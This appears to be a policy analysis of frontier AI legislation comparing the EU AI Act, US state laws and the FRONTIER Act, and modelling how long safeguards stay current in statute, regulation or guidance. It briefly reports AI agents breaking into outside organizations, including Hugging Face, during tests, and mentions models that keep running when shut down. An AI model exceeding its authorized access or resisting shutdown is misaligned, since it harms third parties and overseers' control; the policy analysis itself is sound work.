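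Supporters consider this flexibility the bill's main strength. King argues that technical standards in a statute would become misguided or stop applying. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, expects verifiers to compete and improve their methods, since the government can revoke a verifier's license if its work is inadequate. However, each developer would choose its own verifier. As King says, developers would have reason to avoid slow or incompetent verifiers, but they would also have reason to avoid strict ones. The threat of losing a license would offset this only if officials could recognize weak work. King wants Congress to fund more technical expertise at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

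A verifier's power to change a company's behavior would also be limited. After a critical assessment, the developer would have to describe what it had done or planned to do, and the verifier would give an opinion on whether that was enough. The bill sets fines for refusing access or failing to report. It doesn't clearly penalize leaving a known weakness in place, though later regulations might. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Fathom wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses earlier.

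The bill would also require the government to revoke a verifier's license if new technology made its methods obsolete. This would give verifiers a strong reason to keep their methods current, but it could backfire when nobody has a better method. METR needed more than six months to replace its outdated task suite. If several verifiers had based their plans on the old suite, officials applying the clause strictly might have had to revoke all of their licenses during those months, leaving the largest developers with nobody to assess them. Regulators could avoid this by giving verifiers a fixed period to replace an obsolete test and not letting them count a low score on it as evidence of safety in the meantime.

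## How current laws and bills divide the work

The FRONTIER Act, a bill, would let licensed verifiers propose their own tests, with the government approving their plans. The EU has passed a law with short duties and had experts fill in the detail in a code of practice. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require each large developer to write, publish and follow its own rules.

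| | EU AI Act | State laws | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the statute contains | Four short duties | A duty to publish and follow a framework on listed subjects | The same duty, plus audits, licensing and emergency orders |
| Where the detail is | Code of practice, later technical standards | Each developer's framework | Federal regulations, verifiers' plans, developers' frameworks |
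| Whether the detail binds a developer | No, but a developer that departs from it must show another way of complying | Yes, until the developer changes it | Regulations and frameworks do, verifiers' recommendations don't |
| Who can change the detail | The EU's AI Office with experts and companies, or standards bodies | The developer | The Commerce Department, verifiers and developers |

### The EU's short duties and long code

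Article 55 of the AI Act sets four duties for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing, with standardized protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art". They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents without undue delay, and keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure. The Commission can fine a provider that breaks these rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

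The phrase "state of the art" lets Article 55's first duty change without an amendment. A test that satisfied it in January could fall short by June if models had saturated the test. But the duty also calls for "standardized" tests, and the newest tests are usually the least standardized because evaluators need time to agree on a protocol. METR's November 2026 task suite was probably the best available measure of long software tasks on the day it came out, but nobody else had adopted it yet. A provider that kept using an older, widely used suite could argue that it was standardized, while a regulator could object that it was no longer state of the art.

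The code of practice, which independent experts finished in July 2025, expands the four duties into ten commitments on safety and security. It calls for evaluations that are at least state of the art but doesn't require any particular benchmark. It lists kinds of test a signatory might use, such as question sets, simulations and studies of how much a model helps people. Its examples of mitigations include input and output filters and training a model to refuse. Because these are only examples, a developer could replace refusals with safe completions, as OpenAI did a month later, without anyone having to revise the code.

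Companies can refuse to sign the AI Act's code of practice. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A signatory can rely on the code to show that it complies with Article 55 of the Act, while a company that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. The Commission also considers commitments made under the code when it sets a fine.

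The code is meant to serve only until European standards bodies publish harmonized standards, which have a stronger legal effect. A provider that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, so a regulator must treat it as compliant with the duties the standard covers unless there is evidence to the contrary. This would give companies certainty, but an outdated standard would do more harm than an outdated code. If a standard specified one set of hacking exercises and models then solved them all, a provider could keep claiming the presumption until somebody revised the standard or the Commission withdrew its recognition.

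The AI Act directs the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, to encourage reviews of the code "as appropriate", particularly when new standards emerge, but it sets no fixed interval. Under the code, however, signatories must reassess their own frameworks at least once a year and generally update the safety reports on their most capable models every six months. Developers therefore have to revisit their methods repeatedly even if the code never changes, and revision probably matters most for those methods.

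*Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine sets of rules and proposals for frontier AI up to June 2026. It concludes that the EU's rules cover more models, risks and harms than any American state law. For example, the EU's rules include large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. This breadth makes "state of the art" harder to apply, because the methods for measuring manipulation are much less settled than those for testing whether a model can break into a server.

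### One design in three states

The state laws list subjects that a large developer's framework must address. California's SB 53 requires the framework to describe, among other things, how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies mitigations, uses outside assessors, and decides when it has changed a model enough to need new disclosures. Because the developer makes these choices, one company could set its threshold at a model that helps a novice make a weapon, and another at a model that helps a trained biologist do so. Both would comply, although the second might release a model that the first would hold back.

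A company can rewrite its framework if it publishes its reasons, so the details can change at least as quickly as the EU's code. But the company that decides when to change them also bears the cost of complying with them.

CSIS finds that the most demanding state proposals failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely doesn't appear in the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan. New York legislators removed mandatory outside evaluation from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition. California legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before passing the bill. Under the final versions of both bills, developers only have to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator.

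That history helps explain why the state laws should go out of date slowly. Legislators mostly enacted what companies already did, in terms general enough to fit all of them, so few provisions depend on a method that might fail. It also makes the laws weak where companies' practice was weak. A statute that requires a company to describe its risk thresholds will stay current without improving a careless threshold.

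State officials have little power to strengthen the frameworks. California's Department of Technology can recommend new definitions, and the state's Office of Emergency Services can accept equivalent federal incident reports, but neither can set a minimum standard for a framework. New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services seems to have somewhat more power, since it can make rules to carry out the RAISE Act. Illinois relies on its yearly compliance audit, which isn't done by an agency.

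State legislatures have revised the design surprisingly quickly. California dropped the outside check in September 2025, and within ten months Illinois had enacted it as a mandatory audit. More versions may follow. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, says he will reintroduce a bill on safety protocols, incident reports and whistleblowers that he withdrew earlier in the year.

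Copying another state's bill can also repeat its mistakes, however. California, New York and Illinois all used the same compute threshold, so if it excludes an important model in one state, it excludes that model in all three. A legislature that adds a good idea to another state's bill doesn't necessarily check the parts it copied.

### What the FRONTIER Act would delegate

The FRONTIER Act would add a federal regulator to the states' design. An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to issue minimum requirements for developers' frameworks within 180 days of enactment and review them at least once a year, according to the text from the U.S. House of Representatives. This would address the main weakness of the state laws, because if companies kept writing that they "may consider" a pause, the Under Secretary could require each framework to say what the company will do when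 a model crosses a threshold, without waiting for Congress.

The bill's list of subjects covers slightly less than California's. It requires a framework to cover how the developer identifies thresholds, tests models against them and reviews "such mitigation" before release, but has no separate entry for choosing and applying the mitigation. The regulations could add one, since the listed subjects are only what they must address "at a minimum".

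The yearly review may also produce fewer changes than expected, because federal rulemaking is slow enough that a second review could begin before the first had changed any regulations. The regulations would therefore probably work best if they, too, avoided naming particular tests.

At least every two years, the Under Secretary would review the amounts of computation, revenue and spending that bring a developer under the law, and could raise them but not lower them. The bill requires the Under Secretary to set these thresholds to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in algorithmic efficiency. But as efficiency improves, dangerous models need less computation, which is a reason to lower the compute threshold. Only Congress could do that. Allowing only increases protects smaller companies from unexpected regulation. However, if outside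 estimates are right that GPT-5 was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, the Under Secretary could not adjust the compute threshold to cover a model like it.

Another definition might not cover some changes to existing models. A developer would have to publish a new transparency report when it deploys a new model or makes a "substantial modification". The bill defines this as a significant change in how a model is deployed, such as adding a feature or releasing its weights. OpenAI's May 2026 update to GPT-5.5 Instant changed the model's behavior on gory requests more than the next model generation did. If an update like that added no feature, a developer could argue that it had changed the model and not its deployment. The Under Secretary would have to write criteria for substantial modifications within 180 days, but they would need to stay close to the statutory definition.

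Verifiers would choose the tests, but the Under Secretary could license a verifier only after finding every element of its plan adequate. Panels of experts on particular risks could advise on that decision. The Under Secretary could also set minimum requirements for all assessments and order an extra one at any time, for example after an accident or a major change to a model.

This system would take a long time to start. The largest developers would have a year to hire a verifier after the Under Secretary first licensed one with capacity to take on work. If the bill became law on January 1, 2027, the licensing rules came out on time at the end of June, and the first verifier got its license six months later, developers could wait until January 2029 to hire one. The first report might not arrive until July 2029. At the pace of 2024 to 2026, about 18 models would have taken the lead by then.

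If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could act sooner by suspending or restricting it, first for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of up to 90 days. Each renewal would need a new finding based on current facts. An order would also cover modified copies of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs, so the developer couldn't avoid it through distillation.

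An order could make a restriction depend on whether "specified safeguards or security measures" are in place. For example, the Secretary could bar a company from offering a model for biology questions until it installed a particular filter. This is the only part of the bill that would clearly let an official require a model-specific safeguard by name. The time limit suits this power well because, if the filter stopped working or the company found a better one, the requirement would lapse within 90 days unless the Secretary could justify it again.

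### The missing expiry clause

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. The draft would have overridden state laws on how companies build AI models. Saxena reports that this preemption would have lasted three years unless Congress renewed it. The sponsors then split the draft into 11 bills and put the safety rules in the FRONTIER Act.

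The FRONTIER Act, as introduced on July 23, does not keep the expiry clause. It preempts new state obligations on risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, and neither the preemption nor any other part of the bill has an end date. Rep. Lori Trahan's office named SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws the preemption was aimed at.

The expiry date would have required Congress to defend its rules after three years or let the states regulate again. The federal duties would have stayed in force either way, so expiry wouldn't have left a gap in protection. Without the date, Congress could leave an outdated law alone for decades, and states couldn't improve on it.

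Some critics thought even three years was too long. Fiefia said on December 1 that "three years is a lifetime in AI", according to Keith. Fiefia attributed the three-year limit to the FRONTIER Act, but he apparently had the June draft in mind. His objection therefore applies more strongly to the bill as introduced. A safety group had already complained that the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

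Companies want one set of rules for the whole country. Matt Schruers, who runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, warned on the same panel as Fiefia that states could define AI products differently and that small firms would find it hardest to cope. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites the group's count of 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Complying with that many laws is a burden for a company that sells AI products in every state, but few of them concern frontier safety. The three that do are similar enough that one framework could satisfy most of their requirements, so the case for preempting them is weaker than it looks from the total.

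Read literally, the preemption clause would stop a state from requiring developers to report near misses, a duty that could stay useful through many generations of models. But it might not stop a state from requiring a particular weapons filter, which could be out of date in a year, because a filter isn't a form of disclosure, auditing or reporting. The drafters probably didn't intend this. A neighboring clause, which preserves state rules on how people use AI, suggests that states shouldn't impose any duties on the development or release of models.

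The FRONTIER Act as introduced leaves out two other parts of the draft. The draft counted any "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures" as a critical safety incident, so a serious jailbreak would have been reportable even if nobody was hurt. It also had protections for whistleblowers, which Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists among its main requirements for frontier developers. The introduced bill doesn't seem to preempt the whistleblower protections in California and Illinois.

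### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Obernolte had hoped for a floor vote in December, but the bill doesn't appear to have left committee. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

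On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a new version with "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. She hadn't released the full text by the end of November. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

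A federal floor would let states keep revising the rules, which the July text would have prevented. A state could add a duty to report near misses, and if it worked, other states or Congress could copy it. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises the question of who decides whether a state law is "more protective". Incident deadlines are easy to compare, since 72 hours is stricter than 15 days. Audit requirements are harder to compare, because the July bill has a lower revenue cutoff than Illinois but covers only developers that also spend heavily on AI. Each law covers some developers that the other doesn't, so a court would have to decide whether to compare the laws as a whole or one company at a time.

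The new majority can't pass the bill alone. Democrats are four votes short of the 60 they normally need to end debate in the Senate, and well short of the two-thirds they need in both houses to override a veto. In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would override state laws, so President Trump may have little interest in a bill that keeps the strictest of those laws.

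The federal Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until Congress creates a safety agency. Crowell & Moring report that the bill defines superintelligence partly by the ability to speed up AI research, get into secured systems without authorization and keep running when a person tries to shut it down. Defining it by capability avoids the problems of a compute threshold, but some of these criteria would go out of date in another way. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face two months before the bill appeared, so the unauthorized access criterion no longer separates a future superintelligence from existing models.

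Representative Ted Lieu plans to push for a bill requiring companies to keep a technical means of shutting down their AI systems, an idea state legislators had dropped. The duty isn't tied to a particular model, but engineers would have to check that the shutdown method still worked for each new model and for agents running on other companies' computers. Senator Mark Warner would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology lead a process to test and verify models. Under his approach, a public body would choose the methods, whereas the FRONTIER Act would have private verifiers propose them.

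Federal testing currently depends on agreements with companies. CSIS reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, and that a June executive order set up a voluntary process for early access. The center can change its tests at any time because no law prescribes them, but no law requires a company to keep cooperating if it dislikes the results.

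### What the companies asked for

In 2025, while state legislators were debating their bills, Anthropic proposed the Frontier Model Transparency Framework for use at the federal, state or international level. It would have required only the largest developers to disclose their safety practices. CSIS compared nine texts and ranked the framework among the lightest, along with the commitments that 20 companies signed around the 2024 Seoul summit. The framework was the only one of the nine without security measures, which CSIS found surprising given how valuable model weights are.

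Like the state laws, the proposal would have aged well because it left nearly all technical choices to companies. This also suited Anthropic, which already published a framework and would have had to change little. A company's support for a flexible law is therefore poor evidence that the law would change what companies do.

OpenAI has moved toward requesting more specific duties. In 2023 it argued for licensing powerful models, and after the Hugging Face attack it asked California to require monitoring during training and testing. Under that proposal, the statute would require monitoring but leave the technique open.

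### Arguments over private verifiers

Outside review has supporters on several sides. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told an industry conference in September that both large developers and safety advocates supported disclosure and third-party auditing. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who studies AI risk, called the FRONTIER Act a "positive step" in the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026), because it recognizes that frontier AI needs dedicated oversight. He was praising oversight in general, not the choice of private verifiers.

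Fathom and King support private verifiers mainly for their flexibility, but developers could choose lenient ones. The bill partly addresses this through its licensing rules. If a model that a verifier approved turns out to lack acceptable safeguards, the Under Secretary must revoke the verifier's license, unless the verifier had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This gives verifiers a reason to report problems even when their clients would prefer they didn't.

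The bill weakens that incentive by protecting verifiers from lawsuits. If a catastrophe happened, victims could sue a verifier only over death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. A verifier that carelessly relied on a saturated test might lose its license but wouldn't have to compensate anyone. Without some protection, few firms might assess a model that could cause billions of dollars in damage, and insurers might not cover those that did. But the bill could have capped verifiers' liability for negligence instead of removing it.

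Nobody knows whether enough good verifiers would apply. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, report every year on how many verifiers exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are from the AI industry. Those reports could show Congress that the system was failing, but they wouldn't provide a replacement. A public testing body like the one Warner proposes would avoid the conflict of interest, but it would hire and buy more slowly and be more exposed to political pressure. Having the government choose the verifier and the developer pay would remove the worst conflict and keep the verifiers' flexibility.

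### Which safeguards the laws name

Neither the four enacted laws nor the FRONTIER Act requires refusal training, a classifier or a particular test. Article 55's reference to adversarial testing comes closest, but that is a broad type of evaluation. The EU code mentions refusals and filters only as examples. Legislators have so far avoided writing the shortest-lived techniques into statute. The main exception is the compute threshold, which appears in all five texts.

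In the table below, "fixed" means the statute sets out the duty and its main terms. "Delegated" means a code, a standard, a regulator or a licensed verifier supplies the content. "Developer" means the company chooses, even if it must describe its choice. The EU column includes the code of practice.

| Safeguard | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | SB 315 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
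| Refusal training | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Input and output classifiers | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Capability evaluations | Delegated | Developer | Developer | Developer | Delegated |
| A particular named test | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Compute threshold | Fixed, but the Commission can change it | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed, but the Under Secretary can raise it |
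| Incident reporting | Duty fixed, deadlines delegated | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Security of model weights | Delegated | Developer | Developer | Developer | Delegated |
| Duty to have a safety framework | Delegated | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Outside evaluation or audit | Delegated | Developer | Developer | Fixed | Fixed |
| Licensed review of adequacy | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Delegated |
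| Whistleblower protection | Fixed | Fixed | Absent | Fixed | Absent |

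## A test for choosing between statute, regulation and guidance

Most safeguards for frontier models combine a duty that can last for years with a technique, list or number that goes out of date sooner. The six examples below show how long each technique, list or number lasted and what a legislature could have written instead.

| What someone specified | How long it lasted | Why it went out of date | Duty that would have survived |
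|---|---|---|---|
| METR's enlarged task suite | 14 weeks, for the strongest models | Models improved | Test models for dangerous abilities |
| SB 53's list of reportable incidents | Under 10 months | Agents caused a new kind of accident | Report serious incidents |
| Anthropic's 2025 weapons filter | 12 months | Attackers found gaps, and Anthropic found a cheaper design | Keep models from helping people make weapons |
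| The 10^26 compute threshold | Under two years, if outside estimates are right | Training became more efficient | Regulate developers of the most capable models |
| OpenAI's policy of outright refusal | 29 months | OpenAI found a better method | Keep models from giving meaningful help with crime |
| Regular password changes | 13 years | Research showed that they backfired | Check who is logging in |

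None of the duties in the last column specifies exactly what a company must do. For instance, someone has to decide which incidents are serious. Knowing how soon a list of those incidents will go out of date doesn't settle whether a legislature, an agency or the company should write it. A rule that lasts also isn't necessarily a good one. The password rule lasted 13 years but probably did little good at any point.

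### Eight questions

Schuett and colleagues offer probably the most detailed method for making this choice. They distinguish legislation, regulation and voluntary standards, which roughly match statute, regulation and guidance. Four of their questions set a limit on how specific a requirement should be at any level:

- How well do people understand the risk?
- Is it clear what behavior would reduce it?
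- How important is it for companies to know in advance exactly what the law requires?
- Do the companies' incentives match the aim of the requirement?

Another four help to decide who should fill in the detail:

- How much expertise and information does each body have?
- How often will the requirement need updating, and how hard is that for each body?
- Do the body's own incentives match the aim of the requirement?
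- Can a higher body oversee a lower one, or take the task back?

Three things favor writing a duty to filter requests for help with weapons as a general requirement. Experts understand the danger in outline but disagree about how much a model adds to it. The best design isn't clear, since Anthropic replaced its own within a year. Legal certainty also matters less than usual, because only a few large companies would have to comply and they can afford lawyers. However, these companies want to avoid a disaster but lose customers when a filter blocks harmless questions. That is a reason for a specific rule, though close oversight could serve the same purpose. The companies know the most about their filters and can update them fastest, so an agency would do better to let them fill in the detail and supervise their designs than to write one itself.

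A safeguard's useful life matters mainly to one of the test's eight questions, the one about updating. A legislature that chose between statute, regulation and guidance by useful life alone would ignore whether the people writing the detail knew enough, or wanted the safeguard to work.

The right level of detail can also change. American regulators at first gave nuclear power plants specific rules, but these were burdensome and didn't prevent accidents such as the one at Three Mile Island. From the 1990s, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission moved toward general principles. Schuett and colleagues expect frontier AI regulation to move from principles to specific rules instead. They point out that nuclear regulators started with more expertise than the industry because the military had developed the technology first, an advantage AI regulators don't have.

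### Verdicts on evaluations, reporting and security

Schuett and colleagues applied their questions to nine safety practices. They concluded that requirements for capability evaluations should stay abstract at all three levels, even in voluntary standards. Their main reason is that the best way to elicit a model's full performance differs between models, and the developer knows its own model best. Their conclusion goes further than the rule of thumb that short-lived measures belong in guidance.

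METR's experience mostly supports them, because a standards body could hardly have adopted the enlarged suite before it went out of date. But organizations outside the developers can contribute more than this verdict suggests, since METR and the UK AI Security Institute designed some of the most informative tests.

Schuett and colleagues favor quite specific reporting requirements, because governments know roughly what information they need and companies have commercial reasons to withhold it. They want regulators to write the details, since industry can influence standards bodies more easily. The break-ins of 2026 only partly support the case for specific requirements. Specific deadlines and recipients for reports would have worked well, but California's specific list of incidents probably didn't cover the break-ins. A statute could set the deadline and the recipient, and let an agency add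 new kinds of incident to the list.

They put security in the middle. AI security is a young field, and the right controls depend on how each company has built its systems. But national security agencies have long experience with spies and hackers and could help regulators write fairly detailed requirements.

Schuett and colleagues would keep requirements abstract for filters and other measures against misuse. Standards bodies could set an objective, such as a level of resistance to jailbreaks, without choosing the technique.

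### Seven assumptions, two years later

Schuett and colleagues (2024) advise starting with principles and close oversight. Their advice depends on seven assumptions, and they accept that more detailed rules might be better if some of those assumptions are wrong.

| Assumption | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| People understand the risks poorly, and the risks change quickly | Stronger, after models broke into outside organizations during tests |
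| Many safety practices are still new | Weaker for filters, still true of evaluations |
| Developers are best placed to improve safety practices | Mixed, since developers built the leading filters but outsiders built many of the leading tests |
| Developers' incentives don't match the public interest | Stronger, since Anthropic cited competition when it dropped its promise to pause |
| Regulators lack expertise and information | Weaker on expertise, still largely true of information |
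| Regulators can judge companies' practices better than they can write detailed rules | Doubtful where the evidence is poor |
| Developers can cope with legal uncertainty | Still true of the largest, less so of smaller companies that pass the compute thresholds |

Governments have gained expertise and some power. The UK AI Security Institute has its own skilled testers, and CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) reports that amendments to the EU AI Act expanded the AI Office's enforcement powers. But governments still lack some information. Illinois officials, for example, will get only redacted audit reports.

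The assumption that regulators can judge companies' practices matters most, because a general duty works only if somebody can tell whether a company has met it. When tests are saturated, or when different kinds of evidence conflict, as they do in biology, judging a safeguard may be almost as hard as designing one. The state laws avoid this problem by not giving any agency the job of deciding whether a framework is good enough.

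More detailed rules wouldn't help much here, because an agency that can't judge a filter can't write a good specification for one. Making developers produce better evidence would help more. Schuett and colleagues suggest requiring a "safety case", a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough. They also suggest that some regulators could work permanently in developers' offices.

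### How often a rule would be current

A simple calculation shows why the speed of updating still matters. It is only an illustration, and the delays in it are assumptions. Let L be a safeguard's useful life, D the delay between specifying it and bringing the rule into force, and R the time between revisions. If every revision brings in a newly specified safeguard, the share of time that the rule is current is

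min(1, max(0, L − D) / R)

The safeguard has already used up D months of its life when the rule takes effect. The rule then stays in force for R months, but the safeguard works only for the first L − D of them.

For this test, we assume that a statute takes 12 months to come into force and that the legislature revises it every 36 months. The equivalent figures are 6 and 18 months for regulation, and 2 and 6 months for guidance. A safeguard with a useful life of 14 months, slightly longer than Anthropic's 2025 filter lasted, would work for only two months after the statute took effect and then be out of date for the 34 months until the next revision.

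| Useful life | Statute | Regulation | Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 weeks (METR's enlarged suite) | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| 14 months | 6% | 44% | 100% |
| 29 months (OpenAI's refusal policy) | 47% | 100% | 100% |
| 120 months | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A safeguard needs a useful life of at least D + R to be current all the time. With these figures, that is four years for statute, two years for regulation and eight months for guidance. The METR suite has too short a useful life for all three, which supports the view that even voluntary standards shouldn't name a test.

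The calculation treats a safeguard as fully effective until its last day and useless afterwards, but most safeguards decline gradually. If an outdated safeguard keeps half its effect, the safeguard with a 14-month life would provide 53% of its full protection if written into statute and 72% if written into regulation. The three levels still rank in the same order, but the differences between them are smaller.

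A detailed rule that soon goes out of date also wastes the effort of writing it. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compared rules, whose content lawmakers settle in advance, with standards, whose content a court or agency settles after people have acted. (Standards here doesn't mean technical standards.) A speed limit is a rule, and a duty to drive carefully is a standard. Rules usually cost more to create, while standards usually cost more to interpret and apply. People are also less likely to act as the law intends if finding out what it requires is expensive.

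Suppose a detailed filter rule costs $2 million to write and saves $100,000 in legal and technical work each time someone decides whether a model complies. The rule pays for itself after 20 decisions. If developers and regulators make four decisions a month, a statutory rule that works for two months saves only $800,000, while guidance that stays current for its full six months saves $2.4 million.

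Kaplow also distinguished when lawmakers settle a command's content from how detailed the command is. California's 15-day reporting deadline, for example, is settled in advance and very simple, so a legislature can be precise and still write something that lasts.

### Revision times in practice

The EU revised the AI Act faster than the calculation assumes for a statute. The Commission published the proposed amendments on November 19, 2025, and they took effect about eight months later, on July 27, 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). The Act had entered into force on August 1, 2024, about 24 months before this first revision took effect (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, 2026). At that pace, a safeguard with a 14-month life would be current 25% of the time, compared with 6% under the assumed figures.

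The EU may find that speed hard to repeat. The amendments mostly postponed duties and adjusted details, and IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* (2026) says the Act's overall structure stayed intact. Legislators also had a deadline, because duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, were due to apply from August 2, 2026, according to the National Law Review (2026). The amendments took effect six days before that date and moved it to December 2, 2027.

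Other texts have changed at very different speeds:

| Text | Interval | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (statute) | From signature to the start of the audit duty | 18 months |
| EU compute threshold (the Commission can change it by delegated act) | From entry into force to the first change | Over two years, apparently with no change yet |
| NIST's password advice (guidance) | From the 2004 guide to the reversal | 13 years |
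| METR's task suite (private test) | From the warning to the replacement | Over six months |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (company document) | Between versions in 2026 | 27 to 43 days |

The three levels overlap much more in practice than in the calculation. If an agency updated its guidance only every 13 years, guidance that named a safeguard with a 14-month life would be current about 8% of the time, hardly better than a statute. A legislature deciding where to put a requirement should therefore check how fast the agency or standards body that would update it has worked before, and whether a replacement for the safeguard will exist when it is needed. An agency that could rewrite its guidance in a week would still have had to wait months for METR's new suite.

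### Objections to sorting by useful life

A duty can last for decades because it requires very little. Anthropic could drop its promise to pause and still meet California's requirement to publish a safety policy. If an up-to-date filter prevented 40% of some harm and an outdated one prevented none, a statutory filter rule that was current 6% of the time would prevent about 2%. If a duty to publish a safety policy also prevented 2%, a legislature would gain almost nothing by choosing that duty for its durability.

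The best reply is that a legislature can make the durable duty demanding. It can require developers to keep their models from helping people make weapons, and leave the design of the filter to regulation or guidance, which is easier to change. Publication duties still help because they give regulators information needed to enforce the demanding duties.

Guidance may do less good than regulation because companies can ignore it. For a safeguard with a 14-month life, guidance does more good only if more than 44% of companies follow it. This comparison assumes that every company obeys the regulation and that companies that ignore guidance do nothing. The threshold rises to 72% if outdated safeguards keep half their effect. Some companies will refuse to follow guidance, as Meta did with the EU's code of practice.

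A legislature can reduce this problem by attaching the guidance to a binding duty, as the EU does. A company that departs from the guidance must then justify its own measures. This works only if the regulator asks for evidence and can judge it.

Agencies and standards bodies may also be slower than legislatures. The EU's legislature amended the AI Act in 2026, while the Commission, which has a quicker procedure, apparently left the compute threshold unchanged. Schuett and colleagues warn that updating voluntary standards can be slow when many parties have to agree. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) describes how American rulemaking has become so complicated and legally risky that agencies increasingly avoid it. They turn instead to guidance and informal enforcement, which are less transparent and less accountable to the public.

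One remedy is for the statute to set the agency a deadline and a consequence for missing it. For example, if the agency didn't update its list of accepted tests in time, companies could no longer rely on the list. That wouldn't make the agency faster, but it would give companies a reason to press for an update.

Dickinson would go much further and avoid most technology-specific law. He argues that general law on harm, fraud and contracts already covers new technologies and adapts as courts decide cases. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack gives this view some support, since the state relied on public nuisance and unfair competition, while its AI statute probably didn't even require a report. But courts usually act after the damage is done, and no payment could make up for an attack that killed thousands of people. General law needs little updating and is a useful backup for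 AI-specific duties, but it can't replace testing before release.

Companies may shape the detail to suit themselves whether it is in statute, regulation or guidance. Dickinson expects the largest technology companies to influence the rules meant to constrain them, and guidance is especially exposed because the people who write it depend on the companies' expertise. Putting the detail in statute wouldn't solve this, since companies lobby legislators too, and a concession in statute is harder to reverse. Schuett and colleagues suggest that regulators keep the power to decide whether following a voluntary standard counts as complying with the law, so that a standards body under industry influence doesn't make the final decision.

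Courts may limit what a legislature can delegate. American agencies have had less freedom to interpret ambiguous statutes since *Loper Bright*. Schuett and colleagues explain that delegated acts in the EU can supplement or amend only the non-essential parts of a law. A legislature can lower this risk by stating exactly what the agency may change, on what evidence and within what limits.

Those powers should be broad enough to replace a measure that has stopped working. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), written at the governor's request, recommends mechanisms for updating the values of legal thresholds and, if necessary, replacing the metrics themselves. California's SB 53, which became law three months later, gives no agency that power. The report also warns that early choices in technology policy can last a long time, as the 10^26 threshold has.

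### Tools between the levels

Legislators have several ways to keep a statute in force while what it requires in practice changes. One is an outcome duty, which states the result and leaves the method to the company, for example by requiring that a model not give meaningful help with a biological weapon. The duty still applies when techniques change, but any number attached to it, such as the minimum number of hours that safeguards must resist experts, may go out of date.

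Companies can also game the measurement. Schuett and colleagues cite the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in diesel cars recognized emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Regulators can make this harder by varying their tests and checking results in normal use.

A state-of-the-art clause, like the one in the EU's AI Act, needs no amendment to stay current, but regulators and companies may disagree about what it requires. An agency could reduce these disputes by publishing a list of methods it no longer accepts. Evaluators can usually agree that a saturated test is useless before they can agree on a replacement.

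Presuming that companies comply if they follow a recognized standard gives them certainty but can protect outdated methods. An expiry date would limit this problem, but the presumption must last no longer than L − D to end by the time the safeguard goes out of date. For a safeguard with a 14-month life and the assumed delays, the limit is 12 months in guidance, 8 in regulation and an impractical 2 in statute. After the presumption expired, companies would still have to meet the underlying duty but would need to prove compliance another way.

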